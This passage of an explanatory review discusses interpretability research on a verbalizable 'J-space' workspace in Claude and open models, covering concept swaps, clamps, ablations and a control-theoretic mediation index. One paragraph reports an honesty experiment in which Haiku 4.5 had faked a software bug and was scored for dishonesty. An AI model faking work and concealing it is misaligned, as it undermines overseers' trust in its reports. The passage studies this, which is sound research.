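Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failures with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that do not match their J-lens vectors. Only the first would be a bypass, since the second would mean the swaps had failed to change the central representation.

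Each trial tested only one function, so the experiment shows that different functions can read the same kind of vector, but not that they do so at the same time. The three-receiver version of AFGW did show simultaneous reading, because one packet changed three answers in a single run.

### Dividing a concept in two

A successful swap does not show that the J-space is special, since other directions that represent the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

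They compared the two parts on a simple task in which the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers. For two-hop questions, they instead built the vectors by averaging over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part of these vectors contained about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a swap succeeded only if it changed the model's top answer. The table shows how often each swap succeeded.

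| What changed | Reports | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

For the report experiment, shown in the first column, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part has 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, so in the original vector it is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. Scaling both to the same length makes the J-space part almost four times as strong relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, but not that it has more effect in normal use.

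A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. Adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message made the model report lightning without having said the word earlier in its reply. Across many concepts, the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector. The remainder produced few reports, even when it was several times stronger.

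### How the clamp separates re-entry from a bypass

The remainder changed 28 per cent of the two-hop answers, which could mean that it has a route of its own to the output. It could also mean that a later layer recognised the new concept in the remainder and wrote its name into the J-space, from which other layers then read it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers clamped the J-space. For a question whose unspoken concept is China, the procedure is as follows:

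1. Run the model normally and record how much of each relevant J-lens vector the activations contain, at every layer and position. The relevant vectors are those in the J-space part of the concept, plus the one for its name.
2. Run the model again on the same question, replacing the remainder for China with the remainder for France.
3. At every layer and position of this second run, set the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors back to their recorded values.
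4. Check whether the answer now fits France.

In the notation used for the swap, the third step replaces h with h + V(c₀ − V⁺h), where V now contains all the relevant vectors and c₀ contains the recorded amounts. The clamp has to cover every layer, because any layer can rewrite the J-space, and every position, because attention could bring the new concept back from an earlier token.

The clamp reduced the success rate from 28 per cent to 6 per cent. Out of 90 questions, the number of changed answers fell from about 25 to about 5. The rate would have stayed at 28 per cent if the remainder had reached the output only by its own route, and would have fallen to zero if all its influence had re-entered the J-space, so the result is close to the second case. The 5 remaining changes are the direct effect, and the difference of 20 combines the effect that passes through the J-space with any interaction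 between the two routes. With so few questions, the true rate of direct effects could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per cent.

The clamp may also have hidden part of a bypass, because it keeps the old concept in place. Suppose the clamped J-space adds 2 to the score for "Beijing" and the remainder adds 1 to the score for "Paris" by a separate route. "Beijing" still scores higher, so no answers change even though a bypass exists. Measuring the score for "Paris" would reveal it. Repeating the experiment with the relevant J-lens vectors removed, instead of held at "China", would show whether the remainder can determine the answer when the J-space no longer favors "Beijing".

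The 6 per cent may also overstate the bypass, because the clamp covers only the vectors selected for one concept, and the new concept could re-enter the J-space through related words outside the selection. Holding so many directions fixed at every layer could also make the figure too low, by disrupting the model's calculations and preventing changes that a real bypass would have made. Clamping the same number of unrelated J-lens vectors would measure that disruption.

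The experiment is still good evidence against a strong bypass for these concepts. The remainder contains most of the information about the concept, at least as measured by variance, but it rarely changed the answer without the J-space.

### How much the J-space holds

A workspace should also have limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues counted how many J-lens vectors improved the reconstruction of an activation by more than random directions would. In the middle layers, typically about 25 did. Together these vectors never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

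There are fewer separate ideas than vectors, because several vectors can describe one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained 80 animals, almost all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. The J-space evidently held the category "animal", which the lens displayed as individual animals. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once.

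Calculation seems to need more capacity than holding a concept. When told to think about two categories while copying a sentence, the model could represent both at the same token. When one of the tasks was arithmetic, this was rare. If one task appeared in the lens at a token, the probability that the other did too was only 0.09, compared with 0.29 in a control. The computed answer appeared at least once in 95 per cent of trials with arithmetic alone and in 72 per cent of trials with both tasks.

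These limits apply to one token at a time. Attention can retrieve what the model stored at any earlier token, so the model can recover an idea that has left the current J-space, whereas a person who stopped thinking about the idea might lose it. An experimenter who clamps only the current token therefore leaves a large amount of information at earlier tokens unchanged.

### Which layers it occupies

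The J-space behaves like a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92, with layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last). In this range, a few tokens dominate the lens's readings, which often stay the same from one position to the next. The lens lists mostly noise in earlier layers and the next token in later ones.

All these measures rely on the lens, so the boundaries might reflect the lens more than Claude. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries, for example 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. They then measured how close each layer's activations were to those for each pure country. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, they were close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. The switching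 resembles the ignition that global workspace theory predicts, and it begins where the lens starts to give readable results.

The experiment is evidence that processing changes at that depth, but it is uncertain what the earlier layers contain. The averaged Jacobian has to span many layers between them and the output, so it may miss content that is present. In Qwen, Nanda and colleagues found less distinct boundaries, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude appeared to have one.

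### How widely other parts read and write it

If the J-space broadcasts information, other parts of the network must read from it. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP blocks in the workspace layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not especially amplify the directions that individual neurons write to. They also looked for each neuron's best match among J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions from a neighbouring layer. The share of neurons whose best match was a J-lens vector rose from roughly 15 per cent in the early layers to between 60 and 65 per cent in the workspace layers.

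J-lens vectors would match neurons' input weights to some extent in any network, because a J-lens vector is an averaged gradient, and the gradient at one layer includes the input weights of the neurons in the next. Their match with the output weights of neurons in the preceding layer is more informative, because those weights are not used to calculate the vectors.

The researchers also found attention heads that copy J-space content from one token to another with unusual strength and accuracy. They switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that did this best. In the layers where this mattered most, 67 per cent of the tokens at the top of the lens's list stayed there, compared with 86 per cent with random heads switched off. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. But the model's rate of reporting an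 implanted thought fell from 54 to 9 per cent. These heads matter for at least one task that depends on moving J-space content between tokens, although the model can predict most ordinary text without them.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study AI consciousness, point out in another of the invited reviews that none of this identifies modules. Claude may consist of many overlapping circuits instead of the specialised modules that global workspace theory describes. Its J-space could then influence many circuits without integrating separate modules. The experiments show that later computation combines J-space content with other information, such as the question being asked, but they do not show which part of Claude supplied that content or what each receiver could have done without it. He and Wu knew both of these things for AFGW.

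### Is the J-space special only by definition?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space by what the model can say, and that its effect on what the model says is therefore no surprise. The objection is strongest against the experiments on reports, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on words. It also weakens the comparison between the two parts of a concept, because the search that produces the remainder takes out directions with a large effect on words.

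The objection has less force against the experiments on reasoning. The definition doesn't require "spider" to help determine the number 8, or a planned rhyme to influence the word before it. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's next token from each layer. The tuned lens predicted the next token best and the J-lens worst, but the J-lens found more of the unspoken steps. Removing the J-lens's vector for an unspoken concept disturbed the answers to two-hop questions about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's vector, so the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that mattered most for reaching it.

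Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection between speech and reasoning more directly by training Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The training text contained reflections about honesty and other principles, but no examples of the desired behaviour. After training, the model was more honest about having faked a software bug when no one interrupted it, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the model without this training at 0.25. On a second test, about deceptive instructions, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda regards the experiment as weak evidence for the J-space in particular, because researchers could have arrived at the same training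 from other theories of how language models work.

The J-space's definition excludes any shared content that Claude cannot put into words, and these controls cannot correct for that. The lens would miss such content, and an experimenter would classify it as part of the remainder. The results support the claim that the J-space is a centre for some kinds of reasoning, but leave open whether it is the whole centre.

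### Concepts that the lens cannot name

Even content that Claude can put into words may be missing from the lens, which has one vector per token. Many concepts need several tokens. For example, "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, subtracted the average for other words and corrected for how activations usually vary. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first tokens of the two names could not do this.

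The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as concepts grew longer. But the template lens sometimes listed the final answer too early, and experimenters have to choose its vocabulary in advance. Its success with longer concepts suggests that some of what the J-lens leaves in the remainder belongs to the same centre, so a signal that appears to bypass the centre may be part of it when measured with a different lens.

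Errors in the vectors matter most when an experimenter intervenes. Nanda expects that a slightly wrong vector is good enough for reading a concept, but that removing it would delete only part of the concept and adding it would introduce unrelated content. Such errors may therefore explain some failed swaps and some of the effect that remains after a clamp.

The lens also returns a list of items without showing how they are related. For example, "The doctor called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the doctor" involve the same concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space distinguishes such sentences in three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. A simple probe on the whole residual stream could identify almost perfectly whether a person was acting or acted upon. A probe on the J-space part did worse than one on a random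 set of directions of the same size.

The models clearly represented who did what, but mostly outside the J-space as the lens defines it. To test whether they also used that information without the J-space, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions and compared the damage with that from removing random ones. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the removal specifically impaired the model's ability to say who did what. In the other two models, it caused no such specific damage, as one would expect if information about roles reached the answer by a route around the J-space.

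## Claude's J-space: tasks that go around it

If some models can identify who did what without the J-space, other tasks may go around it too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such tasks by choosing facts that Claude needs for several tasks. They changed how the J-space represented a fact and checked which answers changed.

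### One fact and four kinds of task

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages whose language was obvious but never named. It then had to name the language, infer something from it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Gurnee and colleagues repeated each task after swapping the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, as they had swapped "spider" for "ant". The table shows the results when they swapped Spanish for French.

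| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

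Across eight passages, the swap changed the named language and the inferred answers in essentially every trial. It hardly affected how Claude continued the passages or whether it detected a foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, so Claude represented "Spanish" in the J-space even when the task did not seem to depend on it.

This does not quite show that continuing a text goes around the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's tokens would still have held "Spanish", and attention could have carried it to the continuation. Repeating the swap at every token, including those Claude writes, would rule this out. Also, with only eight continuations, the true rate of changes could plausibly be as high as 30 per cent even if the swap changed none of them.

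The result for detecting a foreign sentence is harder to interpret, because the swap exchanges two concepts without deleting either. After the swap, a token that had represented Spanish strongly and French weakly would represent French strongly and Spanish weakly, so a model that only had to notice two languages could still answer "yes". Removing both vectors would be a better test.

### A line length that appears only on request

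A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to keep track of how long each line is, or it will break the lines in the wrong places. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages of this kind. Claude had to continue the text, state how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. The swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, at every token. These are the results for one passage:

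| Task | Tokens with a number in the lens | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Line breaks at about the right column | Same column |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages showed much the same pattern. An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, so the actual swap seems to have moved the count into the right range without setting its exact value.

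The change from F to S is the best evidence of integration here. Claude never writes a number in this task, so the swap cannot have worked by pushing a number to the output. The swapped vectors also stood for digits, which contain no letters. Some later part of the network must have used the changed count to compute the first letter of the number's name.

The language and the line length go around the J-space in different ways. During the continuation task, "Spanish" was present in the J-space, but changing it made no difference, which suggests that the network did not read the language from there when choosing the next words. The network had not written the line length there in any form that the lens could recognise.

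Swapping two J-space vectors is a weak test when both are nearly absent from the activation. If an activation contains 0.02 units of "46" and 0.01 of "66", exchanging the two amounts changes almost nothing, and the line will break in the same place whether or not the line-breaking circuit reads the J-space. A stronger test would add the vector for "66" at the strength it has when Claude reports a count. If the line still broke at the same column, the circuit would probably not be reading that vector.

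Other properties of a text also appear in the J-space mainly when a question asks for them. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude either to predict the next word of a passage or to name a property of the passage, such as its tense, tone or dialect. Claude's predictions always matched the property. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". But the name of the property appeared in the J-space at few or no tokens of the passage unless the question asked for it. The question came before the passage, and the passage was the same in both cases, so only the question can explain the difference.

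### Removing the ten strongest directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which abilities need the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5 at every token. They used three strengths of ablation, each covering a different number of layers. To disturb the reasoning without deleting the answer, they kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run.

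The ablation removed something Claude needs for reasoning. On two-hop questions, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the strongest ablation. In ordinary text, most next-word predictions changed much less. Those that did change often depended on an unstated conclusion about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

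The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, with the intact Haiku 4.5 as a benchmark for what a smaller model can do.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest strength | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
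| Score falls well below that of Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Smaller loss with written reasoning than without | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested with and without written reasoning |

Some tasks survived the ablation, so it did not simply break the model. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a control that removed random directions over the medium range of layers. A good control should disturb the model as much as the ablation does, but ten random directions normally contain a tiny part of an activation, so removing them disturbs the model much less than removing the ten most active J-lens vectors. In a separate experiment on how Claude describes experience, they used a stricter control that disturbed each token by the same amount as the J-space ablation.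 Running that control on all fourteen tasks would show how much of each loss comes from the size of the disturbance.

The surviving tasks may still use the J-space. The ablation removed ten vectors, but about 25 are typically active in the middle layers. It also spared likely answers, which in some tasks may have spared the concept that matters. When Claude classifies a review as positive, "positive" is both the conclusion and the next word, so the ablation leaves it in place at the position where Claude answers. In a two-hop question, the intermediate concept "spider" is not a likely next word, so the ablation removes it. Sentiment classification could therefore depend on the J-space as much as two-hop questions do and still survive the ablation.

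The same rule may help explain the results on GSM8K. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is more robust because Claude no longer has to hold intermediate results in the J-space once it has written them down. Suppose a problem requires calculating 21, then 42, then 49. A model that answers directly has to keep 21 and 42 in its activations, but if it writes them down, it can read them again as input, so the text becomes a route around the J-space. However, when the model is about to write 42, that number is also a likely next token, so the ablation spares its vector. Both effects protect written reasoning, and comparing it with direct answers doesn't separate them. An experimenter could separate them by also removing the vector for each intermediate result just before Claude writes it, and forcing the correct number into the text. If the next step still succeeded, the written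 number would be enough.

### A bypass or a gap in the lens

A task that seems to go around the J-space may bypass the centre, or it may use parts of the centre that the lens does not detect. In one of the reviews Anthropic invited, Butlin and three co-authors call the model's true workspace, if it has one, the "W-space". They warn that the J-space may miss large parts of the W-space and include content that does not belong there, which would distort any experiment on the J-space as a whole.

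There is some evidence of a gap between the J-lens vectors and the true workspace directions. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of learned features, and picked out the features that best matched the J-space. In the early workspace layers, MLP blocks amplified these features even more than they amplified J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the features are closer to the true workspace directions than the J-lens vectors are.

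Numbers are the hardest case. None of the 48 swaps of number words in the earlier experiment succeeded at normal strength, yet swapping two-digit numbers changed the line length that Claude reported. Results can also differ within one calculation. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate result 42 for 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, since 63 + 7 is 70. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 much more likely, since 63 × 2 + 7 is 133. Later steps evidently used both intermediate results. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Claude may instead represent 4 and 17 in the centre, but along directions other than their J-lens vectors.

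Another experiment shows that Claude can represent the same property in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code hardly moved once its J-space part was removed. They found the same pattern for tense, part of speech and capital letters. Text that actually had the property moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing the property's name into the lens. For instance, a past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The imagined property and the actual one therefore have partly separate representations, though this experiment is evidence only that those representations are present.

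An experimenter could distinguish a bypass from a gap in the lens by transplanting the line length from outside the J-space:

1. Record the average activation for lines of 46 characters and for lines of 66, take the difference and remove its J-space part.
2. Add the remainder while Claude continues a line of 46 characters. If Claude breaks the line sooner, the remainder contains a signal that the line-breaking circuit uses.
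3. Add the same remainder while Claude states the count or gives its first letter, with the number vectors in the J-space clamped at every layer and token.

If the remainder changes only the line break, the signal has a narrow use and probably travels by a bypass. If it also pushes the two answers towards 66 and S, several parts of the network read it without help from the known J-space, so it looks like a part of the centre that the lens did not detect. The clamp is essential because Claude may copy the count into the J-space when asked for it. As with the two-hop questions, the experimenter should also measure the scores for the new answers, here 66 and S. Gurnee and colleagues used clamps of this kind for reports and two-hop questions, but not for line length.

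A bypass would not be surprising here. In another of the invited reviews, Nanda argues that a model benefits from a shared direction for a concept when many circuits write and read it. If only one circuit writes the concept and only one reads it, they can use a private direction instead. The count that determines a line break is a plausible candidate for this.

None of these tests identifies which attention heads or MLP blocks carry information around the J-space, though path patching could. Gurnee and colleagues mapped the arithmetic example using J-lens vectors as the points, but most of the influence on the answer came from the remainder that those vectors don't capture. They have not identified the mechanism that brings content into the J-space when a task requires it.

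### Is it a global workspace?

Global workspace theory predicts that most processing happens outside the workspace, so tasks that go around the J-space are not evidence against its being one. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping one's posture as human examples. Under the theory, only flexible tasks must go through the workspace, such as reporting something or using it in a new line of reasoning. A route around the workspace would therefore be a problem for the theory if it let Claude solve two-hop questions, but not if it only let Claude break lines of text.

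Dehaene and Naccache consider the discovery of the J-space a landmark and find that the language and line-length experiments agree with their theory. They developed the neuronal version of that theory, and their discussions with the Anthropic team during the work led to new experiments, so their commentary is an expert interpretation but not an independent test.

They also point out differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, whereas their theory assigns the workspace to cells with long-range connections. Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself through loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They suggest that successive layers and the model's ability to read its own output may partly make up for the lack of loops. They initially had doubts about ignition and capacity too. Later experiments eased these, but they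 still do not know whether the J-space's limits resemble human ones.

Butlin and co-authors, in their invited review, separate three claims that are easy to conflate when using the term "workspace". The first is that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters and what effect it has. The third is that the stream works like the workspace in global workspace theory, which connects specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the first claim and some signs of a unified stream, but are not convinced that the stream exists. They do not object to calling the J-space a global workspace, as long as readers do not assume that it has every feature described in the original theory.

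The lack of known modules also makes it harder to say what a bypass is. In the traditional theory, automatic processing takes place inside modules that also receive the workspace's broadcasts. The line-length experiment fits two arrangements of such modules in Claude. A single module could both count the characters and break the line, in which case the count never has to leave that module and no information travels between modules outside the workspace. Alternatively, one module could count and another break the line, in which case the count must travel between them by a pathway outside the workspace.

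### What makes a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automaticity in language models. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks go around the J-space is true whatever the experiments show. It becomes a testable prediction only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before they test them.

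Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say in advance whether a given task will need the J-space, and the fourteen tasks show how hard this is. MMLU and TriviaQA both require factual knowledge, but the ablation hurt performance only on TriviaQA. Finding the odd one out and completing an analogy both involve comparing words, but only performance on analogies fell. One can explain such differences afterward, for instance by noting that MMLU's multiple-choice questions already contain the right answer, but the whole list would have been much harder to predict. The paper's best criterion is that a task needs the J-space when an intermediate result has to go to an operation that the context specifies. One can apply this criterion without looking at the J-space, so it is not circular and could be tested on new tasks.

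Research on people offers another way to classify tasks in advance. Some psychologists treat the ability to avoid an obvious response as a sign of conscious processing, since people can give such a response without being aware of what prompted it. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test for Claude. For example, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. In 63 such cases, removing the implied concept's vector from the early workspace layers left Claude's ability to name the concept largely intact, but made Claude fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the concept. Removing the vector of an unrelated concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Naming still depended on the implied concept's vector in later layers, so it bypassed only the early part of the J-space.

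Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test from research on conditioning. People can learn that one signal predicts another without being aware of it if the two signals overlap, but according to the theory, they need awareness to bridge a gap of a second or two. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last (for example, "violin" always leads to "river"), and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's answers when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The theory predicts this, but longer gaps may also make the task harder in general. Comparing short and long gaps that are equally difficult for the intact model would help rule out difficulty as the explanation.

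A third test would repeat the same swap throughout a model's training on one kind of two-hop question. If well-practised tasks run in their own circuits, the model should, with enough training, gradually stop depending on the J-space for those questions. Unlike a comparison between different tasks, this test would keep the question and the form of the answer the same.

### Tests on open models

Outside researchers can run these experiments only on open models, because they don't have access to Claude's activations. Nanda's review includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, but it does not list the language swap, the line-length experiment or the fourteen-task ablation as part of that replication.

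The tools for repeating these experiments are now widely available. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* added ten models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families within days of its launch. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, and *JLence* rebuilt the method for small Qwen and Gemma models on one laptop.

Answering a question about who did what in a sentence seems to require a report, which should depend on the J-space. But in the ablation by Dawlah and colleagues, two of the three models showed no such specific dependence. Either those models can report such facts through a route that bypasses the central representation, or the lens misses the part of that representation that holds them. The transplant proposed for line length could help decide between these explanations.

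## Finding the mediating part of a network when none is labelled

In AFGW, He and Wu knew where the workspace was because they had built it. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by looking for directions that affect what Claude says. Neither approach works for a network that has no labelled workspace and produces no words, such as one recorded by electrodes on a brain. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes a method that needs only a model of how the network's activity changes from one moment to the next. The method scores small groups of nodes by how well they take in activity from the rest of the network and influence it in return. Kanai calls a high-scoring group a Global Mediation Workspace.

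### Into the group, through it and out again

Let x(t) be the activity of all the nodes at time t, and suppose that each time step multiplies it by a fixed matrix M, so that x(t + 1) = M x(t). Each entry of M is the influence of one node on another. Now choose a group of nodes S as the candidate and call the remainder R. If s and r are the activity in S and R, M splits into four blocks:

s(t + 1) = A s(t) + B r(t)

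r(t + 1) = C s(t) + D r(t)

B carries activity from R into S, A carries it forward inside S, and C carries it back to R. D contains all the links within R.

Reachability describes what R can drive in S. An input from the previous step produces the pattern B r in S, an input from the step before that has become A B r, and so on. Over L steps, the patterns that R can produce are combinations of the columns of

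reach = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(L−1)B]

Observability describes what S can change in R. A difference in the activity of S affects R through C after one step, through CA after two, and so on:

observe = [C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(L−1)]

The semicolons mean that the blocks stand one below another. The product of the two matrices is the boundary Hankel operator:

H = observe × reach

Every block of H has the form C A^k B, which describes activity that enters S (B), spends k steps there (A^k) and leaves (C). H is zero when no activity that R can produce in S affects R.

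### A receiver and a sender

Suppose S consists of two nodes. Node 1 only receives, from an outside node P, and node 2 only sends, to an outside node T. Both outside links have strength 1. With P as the only input and T as the only output, B is the column (1, 0) and C is the row (0, 1). If there is no link between nodes 1 and 2, A contains only zeros, so

CB = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

CAB = 0

Now add a link of strength 0.5 from node 1 to node 2. AB becomes the column (0, 0.5), and

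CB = 0

CAB = 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

A pulse of strength 1 at P now reaches node 1 after one step, node 2 after two, and T after three. Its strength at T is 0.5.

A group can therefore contain good receivers and good broadcasters without integrating anything. Without the internal link, a probe on the group would still detect P's signal in node 1. Ablating the group would also change T if node 2 had some activity of its own. The group would pass tests of presence and dependence, even though P could not influence T through it.

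An internal link does not guarantee mediation either. If node 1 also reached T through a third node in S, with a combined strength of −0.5, the two routes would cancel and CAB would be zero again.

### The four parts of the signature

Kanai describes each candidate by four quantities. The eigenvalues λ of the matrix W_in = reach × reachᵀ measure how strongly R can drive S along each of several perpendicular patterns of activity. The eigenvalues of W_out = observeᵀ × observe measure how strongly such patterns in S affect R. The singular values η of H measure the strength of complete routes from R through S and back to R. Each route uses one "mode", a pattern in S that R can produce and that then affects R. The sum of the η is Q, the total strength of mediation.

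- Capacity is Σ √(λᵢ(W_in) λᵢ(W_out)), with both sets of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. It is the value Q would have if the patterns that R drives most strongly were also the ones that affect R most strongly.
- Alignment is Q divided by capacity. It is 1 if S sends out the same patterns that it takes in, and 0 if nothing gets through.
- The number of independent modes is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = ηᵢ/Q. It is 1 if a single mode does all the work and 4 if four modes contribute equally. The signature divides it by the number of nodes in S.
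- Breadth is exp(−Σ π_ab ln π_ab) / m², where m is the number of modules in R and π_ab is the share of the mediated signal's energy that goes from module a to module b. It is 1 if all pairs have equal shares and 1/m² if one pair has everything.

For the two-node group with L = 2, the capacity is 1 and the alignment is 0 without the internal link. With the link, the capacity is 1.25 and Q is 1, so the alignment is 0.8. There are 2 modes, even though only one path runs through the group, because node 2 can hold an older input while node 1 takes in a new one. The number of modes therefore includes successive messages on one path as well as parallel paths.

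Kanai ranks groups of the same size by multiplying the four parts into a single score, the Workspace Mediation Index. The index is a search tool, not a measure of consciousness, and Kanai leaves open which of the four parts conscious access requires.

### A benchmark with decoys

The method's main test is an artificial network of 64 nodes. Forty-eight of them form four specialist modules of 12 nodes each, with weak links between modules. The other 16 form four groups of four: a planted mediator with varied links to and from the specialists, a group that mostly receives, a group that mostly sends, and a dense hub whose nodes have nearly the same inputs and outputs. Kanai also scored a "split aggregate" of two receivers and two senders, and a control group with one node from each specialist module.

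| Group | Capacity | Alignment | Independent modes | Breadth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mediator | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 0.934 | 3.242 |
| Receivers only | 0.112 | 0.965 | 3.477 | 0.860 | 0.080 |
| Senders only | 0.146 | 0.899 | 3.399 | 0.701 | 0.078 |
| Dense hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.926 | 0.668 |
| Split aggregate | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| One node per module | 0.771 | 0.869 | 3.731 | 0.182 | 0.114 |

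Each decoy fails on a different part of the index. The receivers and the senders have almost no capacity, because capacity requires both receiving and sending. The hub has high capacity and perfect alignment, but only one mode. The split aggregate is a larger version of the two-node group without its internal link. Its capacity is close to the hub's, but it takes in one set of patterns and sends out another. When Kanai gradually added the missing links from the aggregate's receivers to its senders, the aggregate's index rose continuously.

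A simpler measure, which combined the group's access to R in each direction without requiring a route through S, ranked the split aggregate above the planted mediator, at 4.107 to 3.074. Several standard measures also preferred a decoy. Kanai scored all 635,376 possible groups of four nodes, and the planted mediator ranked as follows:

| Measure | Rank of the planted mediator |
|---|---|
| Workspace Mediation Index | 1 |
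| Betweenness (how many shortest paths run through the nodes) | 1 |
| Total strength of links | 36 |
| Communicability (all walks to and from the nodes) | 44 |
| Participation (how evenly links spread over modules) | 76 |
| Average controllability | 137 |
| Reachability and observability scored separately | 40,691 |
| Modal controllability | 635,365 |

Betweenness did as well as the new index in this network because many of the shortest paths happened to run through the mediator. But betweenness does not measure how many independent signals a group can carry, or whether the signals that enter the group also leave it.

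The test favored the index, because the decoys are the kinds of group that its four parts exclude. The result therefore mainly confirms that the formula works as intended. Kanai claims only this, and says that the tests do not establish biological validity. A faster search that doesn't score every group found exactly the four planted nodes in 45 of 50 newly generated networks, so the recovery did not depend on one particular network.

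The boundary of the winning group was less clear. The second-best group, with a score of 3.12, replaced one planted node with a node from the hub. Groups of different sizes are even harder to compare. Adding a useful node can raise the index even when the group already contains the complete mediator, so the method does not determine how large the mediator is.

### A high score beside a large bypass

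The blocks of H contain A, B and C, but never D. Kanai deliberately excludes paths within R because the question is what the candidate can mediate. As a result, the signature cannot show how much information bypasses S.

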